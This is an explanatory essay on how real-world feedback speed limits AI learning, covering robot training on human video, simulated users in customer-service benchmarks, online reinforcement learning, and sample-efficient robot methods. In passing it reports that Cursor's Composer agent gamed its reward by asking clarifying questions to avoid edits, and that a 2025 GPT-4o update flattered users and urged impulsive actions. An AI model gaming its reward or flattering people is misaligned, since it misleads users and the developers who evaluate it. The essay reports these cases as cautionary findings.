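| Rate | Hours recorded | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 8,760 a year | 100,000 years |
| Reported rate of the data company micro1 | 160,000 a month | 456 years |
| Figure's claimed rate | 43,200 a day | 55 years |
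| A hundred times Figure's claimed rate | 4.32 million a day | about 7 months |

Figure says that contributors to Index, the dataset behind Helix 2.5, upload 30 minutes of video every second. Spread across Index's 44,000 weekly users, that would be about an hour per person per day, which is believable for people paid to film their chores. Figure also says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, and it has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over 12 months.

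However, Figure is counting hours of recordings of people, whereas Goldberg was counting hours of robot data. Robot data has grown more slowly. NVIDIA's newest robot model, GR00T 2, trained on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or 2.7 years, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). It also trained on 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads.

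### What each kind of recording leaves out

Suppose someone washes a wine glass with a camera strapped to her forehead. The video shows which part she washes first, how she holds the stem and where she puts the glass to dry. It doesn't show how hard she grips, and it contains no motor commands that a robot could copy. It also doesn't show the mistakes a robot might make, such as letting the glass rotate out of a two-fingered gripper.

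| Recording | What it captures | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's camera images, joint positions and movements | Natural human speed and, usually, a sense of touch for the operator |
| Hand-held grippers | How a gripper moves and closes during real work | The movements and limits of the robot's arm |
| Gloves with trackers | Accurate wrist and finger positions | The robot's body and, with most gloves, contact forces |
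| Egocentric video with hand tracking | Natural work in many places, with estimated or measured hand positions | Forces, motor commands and a clear view of hidden fingers |
| Internet video | An enormous variety of people, objects and tasks | Measured movement and often a good view of the hands |

Teleoperation produces the data that most closely match what a robot will experience, but Shi, Peng and colleagues write in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* that hardware and safety confine it to laboratories. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), a dataset made with the robot maker Unitree and the AI platform Hugging Face, is an exception. Operators controlled the whole body of a Unitree G1 humanoid in real homes in Southeast Asia, where it set tables, restocked fridges, swept floors and hung keys on hooks. The recordings combine video from the head and wrists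 with the positions of 29 joints, and more than 148,000 annotations describe the steps of each task. The first release has over 500 hours, about three weeks of continuous recording.

Human-1M, from NVIDIA, is 2,000 times larger. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes it as egocentric video with continuous head and hand tracking and written descriptions. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours and kept another 900,000 private. O'Shei thinks a robot fleet would take decades to record as much by teleoperation, but that depends on the fleet's size. A hundred robots working eight hours a day could match the released part in 125 days, if the company could find a hundred operators and enough families willing to have the robots in their homes.

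Older collections of first-person video contain less information about hands. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex* that the large Ego4D dataset does not include measured hand positions. Their team at Apple therefore recorded 829 hours of video with a headset that tracked every finger joint as people did 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

The internet has far more video. Goldberg counts about 35,000 years of it on YouTube alone, but he thinks researchers will not be able to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. He may be right about precision, but rough estimates have been useful. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 50,000-hour training set, with more than 40,000 hours from internet videos with estimated wrist positions.

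### Turning a hand into a gripper

A head camera moves whenever its wearer looks around, so a hand resting on the sink can appear to jump across the picture. Software has to separate the two movements first. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA project, estimate the camera's path through the room and the position of 21 points on each hand. Together these give the wrist's position and orientation at time *t*, written *W*_*t*. The policy learns to predict

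Δ*W*_*t* = *W*_0^−1 *W*_*t*

which is how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short sequence. This is the same whether the sink is by the window or in the corner. A robot arm can then move its own wrist by the same amount, within its reach.

Fingers are harder because few robot hands have the same joints as a human one. Zheng and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the joint angles that best reproduce the 21 points without bending any robot finger further than it can go. Roboticists call this step *retargeting*. Their robot hand has 22 joints, so it can reproduce much of the human movement.

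A two-fingered gripper keeps much less. Ma and colleagues reduce the whole hand to the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

gripper opening = (*d* − *d*_closed) / (*d*_open − *d*_closed), limited to between 0 and 1

If two fingertips 1 cm apart count as a closed gripper and 11 cm apart as an open one, a hand holding a glass with those fingertips 6 cm apart is converted to a half-open gripper. The conversion discards whatever the other three fingers were doing to keep the glass steady.

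Zheng and colleagues tested how much the detail of finger movement matters. When they trained a policy on wrist movement alone, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors could produce impossible finger poses. Joint angles gave the most consistent results. Finger movements therefore contain some useful information about contact, even though the recordings don't measure force.

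A humanoid also has to keep its balance. *HuGe* (2026) converts recorded head and wrist movements into commands for the G1 and keeps the robot's legs in a fixed standing position. It discards movements that the robot could not follow and recordings with unreliable tracking. This filtering left 47 hours from one part of the EgoVerse dataset.

Developers can also train on video without hand tracking. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video by inferring "latent actions", compact descriptions of what changed from one moment to the next. NVIDIA then trained it on data from a particular robot to connect those descriptions to that robot's motor controls. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents another dataset without recorded actions, suggests using such video to train only the network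 that interprets a robot's camera images.

### Pay, consent and unusable footage

Figure had spent four months building Index and had paid contributors $15 million by the time it announced the system. If contributors had uploaded video at the current rate throughout, Figure would have paid slightly under $3 per hour of video. Contributors presumably uploaded less at first, so the average was probably higher. Payment attracts cheats, so Figure's analysts check samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to get around the automatic filters. The company also discards video that is too similar to what it already has.

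Figure does not report what share of uploads it keeps. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours of footage and kept 50,000. They removed footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped or little happened. The round total suggests that they also cut some footage to reach a chosen size. They kept 98% of one carefully recorded dataset but only 45% of the internet videos. If half of Figure's uploads were usable, its 55 years would become about 110.

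Usable footage can still cover some tasks far more than others. Mopping floors takes up 47% of Humaid's *EgoViz 120* (2026), a 120-hour dataset. The people wearing the cameras agreed to public release, and software blurred their faces and those of people in the background. But blurring faces does not hide a bank letter on the kitchen table, and a wearer can't consent for housemates or visitors. Consent is also less clear when the recording is part of somebody's job. Claru's *Egocentric-100K* lists more than 100,000 hours of manual labour filmed with head cameras, largely in factories, where a worker may find it hard to refuse.

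### What more hours achieve

Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then gave each version robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, including taking one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs and transferring liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except for rolling up a T-shirt, which had 20. The average score rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most. The score includes partial credit, so a robot that picked up the tongs but made no further progress still got 0.4.

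Other experiments also found benefits, but their size depended heavily on the test.

| Experiment | Change in human video | Real-robot result |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, five tasks after robot demonstrations | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues, four tasks after robot demonstrations, with new lighting and tablecloths | None to 50,000 hours | Success rose from 2.5% to 67.5% |
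| Ma and colleagues, 20 zero-shot tasks | 45,900 hours added to 14,600 hours of robot data | Success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% |
| NVIDIA's GR00T 2, 72 tasks | Share of human video raised from 0 to 100% | Success rose from 50% to 70% |

(The GR00T 2 comparison comes from *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.)

Ma and colleagues saw the largest gain when they changed the surroundings, which is where varied video should help most. A policy trained with only one tablecloth may treat it as part of the task, whereas human video shows the same kinds of movement on thousands of surfaces. In their simulated tests, adding hours of video also helped more when the footage covered new tasks and places than when it repeated old ones, which makes the floor-mopping problem more serious than it sounds.

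The gains come slowly, however. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

*L* is the average squared error on videos held back from training, and *D* is the amount of human video. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000.

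Even on that reading, the gains have to shrink before about 3 million hours, where the line reaches zero. Because the published coefficients are rounded, that crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.8 million to 18 million hours. Figure would collect 3 million hours in ten weeks at its claimed rate. The trend could therefore end long before anyone closes Goldberg's gap, and a robot might need some other kind of data by then. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off up to 20,000 hours, and they do not extrapolate further.

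Infobae reports that GR00T 2's average success on 50 tasks the robot had not practised was 40% with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time. But NVIDIA had picked these tasks from those on which the model exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well it would do on an arbitrary new chore. The rise from 40% to 95% is more informative, because it shows how much a few minutes on the robot can add even after 400,000 hours of human video.

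### Levine's sporks

In his blog essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that surrogate data, including simulation, human video and data from hand-held grippers, help only where they overlap with what the robot can do itself. He compares such data to a spork, which can replace a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either. A robot with a two-fingered gripper may learn from a video of someone carrying a glass to the drying rack, but perhaps not from one of someone spinning the glass between five fingertips.

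He expects the overlap to shrink as models improve. A weak model may not distinguish skin from metal, so it applies what it learned from the hand to the gripper. A stronger model can tell them apart and may learn one way of behaving for people and another for robots. Developers could hide the difference, for instance by editing the hands out of the video, but they would also be hiding information that the model could have used. Levine therefore wants surrogate data to supplement real robot data and not replace them. (His company's approach relies heavily on robot data.)

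Optimists, by contrast, expect stronger models to find more in common between people and robots. One reader of the essay pointed to language models, which handle many languages with shared internal representations. Such a model can tell French from English but can still use a fact it learned in one when answering in the other. Zheng and colleagues also cite concurrent research in which pretraining on large, varied data from many kinds of robot enabled a model to learn from people.

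The experiments support Levine on the need for robot data. Zheng and colleagues tried to teach new tasks with one robot demonstration each, plus 100 human demonstrations for every object. They also trained the policy on a large collection of human video and a smaller set of matched recordings, in which people and a robot did similar tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras. The matched set contained about 50 hours of people and only 4 hours of the robot. With both datasets, the robot scored 88% at folding shirts and 55% at unscrewing bottles. When either was left out, it failed.

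Their other results suggest that human video can help even when a robot's hand is less like a human one. The policy had learned finger movements in the format of a 22-joint hand, but it also helped a G1 with a simpler three-fingered hand. After some training on the G1's own data, its success on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of a version trained without human video.

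Recordings of people are closest to the data a robot needs when the task depends little on the body. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned from human video alone to walk to a named place, such as the fridge. The model only had to choose a direction and speed, which are much the same for a person and a robot walking round the same sofa. Figure gives no success rate. Robots less often learn to handle objects without robot demonstrations of the task, but GR00T 2 succeeded at four laboratory procedures it had learned from footage recorded by cameras on people's heads and wrists. The model had already trained on thousands of hours of teleoperation, so this shows transfer to new tasks rather than learning from human recordings alone.

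None of these experiments tests whether the overlap shrinks or grows with model size. They varied the amount of data, but a proper test would also compare models of different sizes trained on the same human and robot data. If Levine is right, human video should add less to the larger models. Zheng and colleagues list the combined effect of more data and larger models as an open question.

Another of Levine's readers asked how much real data a robot needs, given that tennis players learn a lot from drills before they play strong opponents. The tasks NVIDIA selected required less than three minutes of real data per task, on top of the robot data from pretraining. Tasks that depend on touch may require much more. Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that GR00T 2 doesn't use touch signals and sometimes misses small errors, such as a screw that is only half turned. A humanoid that had to wipe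 up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts.

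## Does the limit also apply when the environment is other people?

A software agent that answers complaints handles no physical objects that it could break, and it can hold a thousand conversations at once. Developers can give it an exact copy of a shop's order system to practise on, but not of the shop's customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor make this point about the company's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

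If language models could play customers, pupils and patients convincingly, an agent might learn to work with people almost as fast as AlphaZero learned chess. If they can't, the agent faces its own version of the reality gap and has to learn from real people, who take time to reply, make decisions or recover.

### Customers played by language models

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service, one language model plays a customer from a written brief, such as someone who wants to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red. A second model acts as the agent, with the company's written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and gives a score of 1 or 0. Developers can use a score like this as the reward in reinforcement learning.

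Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with language models in the role of customer, using the same 165 airline and retail tasks and the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The agent's failure rate with that model was about 40% lower than with people.

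People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also about three times as likely to use a polite expression. People gave information in pieces, and one took eight turns to return an air purifier, while the simulated customer took three. When the agent found the wrong booking, another person just repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated customer apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway.

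The automatic score has problems too. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and a third of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. An agent trained on this score would sometimes learn from the wrong examples. (Zhou and colleagues' customers were Americans playing a part, with only three people per task.)

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with real people. The study used 18 retail tasks, spread evenly from those GPT-4o always failed with simulated customers to those it always completed. Its average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, close to the 45.2% it achieved with about 220 Americans. The gaps were larger at particular difficulty levels. With people, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had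 always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Some of the first gap is probably luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five simulated runs in a row about a third of the time. Luck explains the second gap less well. The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that can't be detected by testing with a single simulated customer.

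### Customers who lose interest

The people in both experiments had been given goals, but a real customer may lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one.

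The simulated buyers behaved much like real buyers, but the simulated non-buyers showed resistance in only 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers. The simulated non-buyers were also nearly twice as likely as real ones to be considering the purchase. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve this, because it made the simulated buyers less interested too. An agent trained against these simulated customers could learn to keep pressing when real customers would have stopped replying. Another language model classified the messages, but Chen found the same pattern with a classifier from a different company.

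Newer simulators can be too argumentative instead. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in 1,777 ChatGPT conversations. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time when the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% of the time when it endorsed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's claim that another model judged to be false, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users.

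If a tutoring program praised a wrong answer, a simulated pupil might correct it, but a real pupil would probably believe it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reacted to disagreement more like real users, but pushed back far more often overall.

Simulated users are also unreliable judges of finished work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one that called two agents' work "perfect", although one agent had delivered instructions for making the images instead of the images. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) aims to train more realistic simulated callers to customer service, but it evaluates them partly on the criteria it rewarded in training, so high scores on those criteria are weak evidence that the callers resemble real ones.

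### Medical advice that gets lost

A model capable of answering a question correctly can still fail to help the person asking it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

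When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with people, they mentioned one only about 69% of the time. Fewer than 34.5% of the people's final answers included one, a lower rate than the control group's. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message left out important information. People also had trouble picking out the right suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

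The models did better with simulated patients than with real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the real ones. The three models are now old. A newer one may ask better questions, but a test with simulated patients couldn't show that it had solved the problem.

### Learning from live users

A company with many users can learn from them directly, much as a robotics company learns from its fleet. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

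0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor takes at most two hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update. It can complete at least twelve successive rounds a day, about as many as the robot that puts away leftovers gets in a year. According to the company, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer.

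A programmer may accept a code suggestion and delete it a minute later, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* also counts the characters that programmers keep. It reports a 20% increase in kept characters for a newer Copilot model.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, does longer jobs and improves less. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, but in a comparison on live users, training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by only 2.28%. The agent also learned to game its reward by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

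### When users like the wrong thing

Programmers can usually tell at once whether a suggestion is what they meant to type, but people who ask for advice often can't tell whether it is good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

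The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the main reward, and says user ratings probably amplified it. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

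Within days, live use exposed flattery that earlier tests had missed. It could be caught that quickly because flattery is visible in the conversation itself. But if a chatbot talks someone into leaving a good job, the thumbs-up arrives straight away, while the harm may not be apparent for months.

### A lesson rated today

Suppose a tutoring program teaches fractions in September and its pupils take an exam in December. The pupils can also rate the lesson the same day and take a quiz two days later. If the developers wait for the exam, they get about three rounds of improvement in a school year, however many pupils they have. If they use the ratings and quizzes, they can get many more, but only if the lessons that score well are the ones pupils still remember in December.

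Roediger and Karpicke (2006) tested something similar in *Test-Enhanced Learning*. They had 120 students read one short passage twice. The students read another passage only once, then wrote down what they remembered. The table shows how much they recalled on a final test.

| Time of final test | Passage read twice | Passage read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
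| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A developer who tested after five minutes would choose the wrong method, but one who tested after two days would make the same choice as one who waited a week. In a second experiment, the students who only reread the passage were the most confident they would remember it but remembered the least a week later. Ratings can also mislead over longer periods. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in the current course but worse in later ones.

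An early measure can be useful even if it is imperfect. Suppose the developers try a hundred versions of the lesson and keep the one with the best quiz result. If quiz and exam results have a correlation of *r* across versions and follow a bell curve, the developers get, on average, a fraction *r* of the improvement they would get by choosing on exam results. With *r* = 0.5, they get half the improvement after two days instead of three months, and can then start the next round. If *r* is negative, faster rounds make the tutor worse sooner. Neither study measured *r* for a term of fractions, and it may fall as the program finds ways to raise quiz scores that produce no lasting gains by December.

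### A clue from the future

Hospitals have many records with known outcomes, which can be used for training without waiting for new outcomes, but these records can be misleading. Epic's sepsis predictor is an example because it used doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as an input. It did well in validation but badly in hospitals.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten and orders antibiotics, and the diagnosis enters the record at noon. A model that sees the record as it stood at eleven can use the prescription to predict the diagnosis. But a useful warning has to come before ten, when the doctor hasn't yet ordered the antibiotics. Machine-learning researchers call this *leakage*. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this input to a sepsis-prediction tool as "a feature from the future", and add that the tool overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

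More records would not have fixed this, because they would have contained the same clue. Epic could have run the tool silently in a few hospitals and saved each prediction before doctors acted. Sepsis develops quickly, so such a trial would not have had to take years, but it would have required real patients.

### What nobody wrote down

A shop's policy may allow returns for 30 days while its staff quietly give regular customers 40. Unwritten customs like this are one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent may have to learn separately in each organisation.

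Zhou and colleagues' result is evidence against a strong version of this claim. GPT-5.2 handled most requests from real people with only a written policy and a set of tools, and no practice period at the company. However, τ-bench's companies are fictional, and its score doesn't depend on any unwritten customs. The test has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its tasks, which is partly why Seshadri and colleagues used the older GPT-4o.

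Cursor's experience suggests that organisations have a lot in common but still differ. The company improved Tab with data pooled from all its users and is now exploring versions of Composer for organisations whose code follows unusual patterns.

An agent may not need any training to learn a local custom. A supervisor who sees it refuse a regular customer's return on day 35 can add a sentence to its instructions, and the agent can apply the new rule in its next conversation. This works for customs that staff can put into words. But an experienced employee may sense that a caller is about to cancel without being able to explain how they know. To learn to do the same, the agent would probably need many recordings of the company's own calls, and would have to wait to find out which callers left.

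## Could better learning methods make slow feedback matter less?

A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours of practice. At an average of 25 mph, that is 1,250 miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about three minutes. If a person needs so little feedback from the road, then robots need vast experience because of today's learning methods, not because of the physical world. Better methods could remove that need, even though tasks in a real kitchen would still take just as long.

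### What a learner driver already knows

People usually reply that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. Levine told Patel that a 16-year-old has had a lot of time to learn about the world, and that nobody would let a five-year-old drive. At 14 waking hours a day, 16 years come to about 82,000 hours of seeing, moving and touching. Fifty hours of driving practice add less than 0.1% to that. The teenager also inherited a nervous system that evolved for moving among solid objects.

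Evolution can't have passed on much recorded experience, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into roughly 750 megabytes. The recording of one phone-packing attempt by an AgiBot robot is twice that size. So evolution must have supplied mainly a good starting structure and way of learning, and engineers might find an equivalent. No one knows how long that would take, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

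The amount of experience in a childhood is easier to match. The human video used to train NVIDIA's GR00T 2 lasts about five times as long as a 16-year-old's waking life. Yet without a demonstration, the model failed at unfamiliar tasks more than half the time. Either the video lacks something that children get from using their own hands, or the model learns too little from each hour, and probably both.

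Learner drivers also have an advantage in testing. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because millions of earlier drivers have shown how people who pass that test go on to drive. A new robot policy has no such record, so it needs long test runs even if it learned quickly.

### One task in an afternoon

Some robots already learn single tasks quickly. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that trains robot arms on one task at a time. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The arms learned to push a memory card into a motherboard and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. On each of 12 tasks, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of about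 50%, in most cases with the same amount of human help.

Before practice starts, a person spends about five minutes recording successes and failures, steering the robot through each, to train a success detector. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, somebody watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck. The system stores everything, so it can learn from each attempt many times, and it trains on equal shares of human data and the robot's own attempts. Its vision network has already learned from ordinary photographs, and a separate controller limits the arm's force so that a random movement does no damage.

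The trained robot took 4.8 seconds to insert the memory card, so it could have made at most about 1,100 attempts in its hour and a half of training. Google's robot arms made 800,000 grasps in 2016, although they had to handle many different objects.

Luo and colleagues tried training the robot without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and it never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard. Each policy also does only its own task. If a household had 200 such tasks and each took two hours, somebody would have to watch a robot practise for ten working weeks. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

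Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, reduce the practice further. They first train a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then freeze it and learn only a correction:

movement = imitation policy's movement + learned correction

When a person takes over, the difference between the person's movement and the frozen policy's gives the correction network an exact target. The system also subtracts reward for the last few movements before the takeover, since those probably caused the problem. After ten minutes of practice, this method beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, which included routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. Each training run was repeated three times and tested from 50 starting positions.

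Luo and colleagues had tried an earlier method of learning corrections, but it failed completely on two of three tasks because the underlying imitation policy was too weak. The exact targets from human takeovers seem to have been decisive, since Iavorskaia and colleagues found them critical to performance.

### Adapting without retraining

HIL-SERL changes a network's weights for every new task. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights fixed once the robot is deployed and instead gives the policy a memory of its recent attempts, including the camera images, its movements and whether it earned a reward. Language models adapt in much the same way when a user corrects them during a conversation.

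The policy must first learn to use such a memory, so Shi and colleagues trained it on sequences of progressively better attempts. For a task that involved putting fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, each sequence began with an attempt by a π0.5 policy working alone, which succeeded 35% of the time. A person steered the first third of the next attempt, two thirds of the one after that, and nearly all of the last, which succeeded 93% of the time. A network that learns to predict the movements in many such sequences can learn the pattern of improvement and continue it in its own attempts.

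In 45 real runs with fruits from the training data, ordinary π0.5 succeeded 21 times. The robot with a memory succeeded in 19 of its first attempts, 22 of its second, 27 of its third and 28 of its fourth. Luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one between its first and fourth attempts about one time in twenty, so the improvement is probably real. Its lead of 28 to 21 over ordinary π0.5 is less certain, because luck would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The robot also did better than π0.5 in 25 runs with a pepper and a pot that were not in the training data.

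Most of the system had already been trained for robot work. It used π0.5, which was trained on thousands of hours of robot data, plus extra training on the fruit task. The paper's main text implies about 140 recorded attempts for this extra training, but its appendix lists 391. In simulation, the method raised average success on six unfamiliar tasks from 53.3% to 60.6%, about the same as reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights.

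In another experiment, closer to what a family might want, a robot had to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and it could tell which was right only from the reward. Over 44 runs, its success rate rose after the first attempt. The demonstrations lasted 12 seconds each, so a robot working at that speed could learn an owner's preference in under a minute. The robot in the experiment already knew how to grip the adapter and only had to learn which plate to use.

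Better sample efficiency reduces the number of attempts a system needs, but it doesn't shorten the wait for feedback after each one. It could help a kitchen robot learn where the good glasses go in four attempts, provided that somebody tells it after each one whether it was right. If the owner discovers each mistake only the next evening, those four attempts still take four days.

### A general model at the controls

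In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a robot with a few ready-made skills needs to learn anything more to work in a new kitchen. At Stanford, they connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid that could already walk to a place, pick things up, put them down and open drawers. As the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, Astra chose where to look, then used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. When somebody asked for medicine that was out of sight, the system used stored images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over.

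The kitchen and the requests were new, but the movement skills and Astra's general knowledge were not. Huh and colleagues demonstrate two jobs, tidying the kitchen and fetching the medicine, which shows that the combination can work but not how often it does. Part of the clip in which the robot takes an object out of a drawer runs at 14 times normal speed, so the robot is also slow at some steps.

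General knowledge worked much less well in a similar system that was tested in more trials. In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B control a G1's posture, hands and steps. The model selects points in the camera image, receives their positions in space and sends a command, which a separate network turns into balanced movement.

| Training for the model | Success in 180 simulated episodes |
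|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| None, with the much larger Qwen3.8-Max | 12.2% |
| 2,500 simulated examples of five basic jobs | 51.1% |
| Five examples of each test task | 90.0% |
| Both the basic jobs and the five examples | 95.0% |

The model could identify what to do but not how far a humanoid can reach or when it has to crouch. A few examples fixed most of these errors, although the test tasks were fairly similar and most used the same cracker box. On a real G1 robot, the model trained only on the basic tasks, with no real-world data, carried a box to another table in 13 of 20 trials and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. With so few trials, its true success rate at carrying could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

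The robot's hands were plain rubber, so it held the box between its palms. The robot also finishes each command before the model checks the scene again. A wet glass can slip in a fraction of a second, so the skill that controls the grip has to react without waiting for the language model. A general model can therefore save a robot much of the practice needed to plan a chore, but very little of what it needs to keep hold of a glass.

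### Would automated research solve robotics?

AI systems might also find better learning methods themselves. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* examines the popular assumption that powerful AI would quickly solve robotics. Automated researchers could improve algorithms, network designs and simulators on a computer. They could also test a better AI researcher that way, but they would need a physical robot to find out whether it learns faster.

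AI already does some of the computer work. Astra built HomeBody's simulated kitchen, and Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the programs that produced their training examples. But a person still judged every trial on their real robot.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much this can help. If physical tests take a share *f* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then

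overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

If tests take a quarter of a project's time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole project goes 3.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 4 times faster. To do better, the researchers have to reduce the testing, for instance by rejecting bad policies in simulation, or run the tests on more robots at once.

Testing takes up a larger share of development time as robots improve. Researchers need about 80 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. At four minutes a trial, one robot could finish in 11 hours. They need about 47,000 trials of each policy to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, which would take more than 6,000 robot-hours. Automated research should therefore speed up early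 improvements in reliability much more than later ones.

Hardware research also requires physical tests. Inference Magazine cites a robot hand that can lift only 4 kilograms, while an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. AI could suggest new materials or places to put touch sensors, but somebody would still have to make the hand and see whether it survives a month of hard use.

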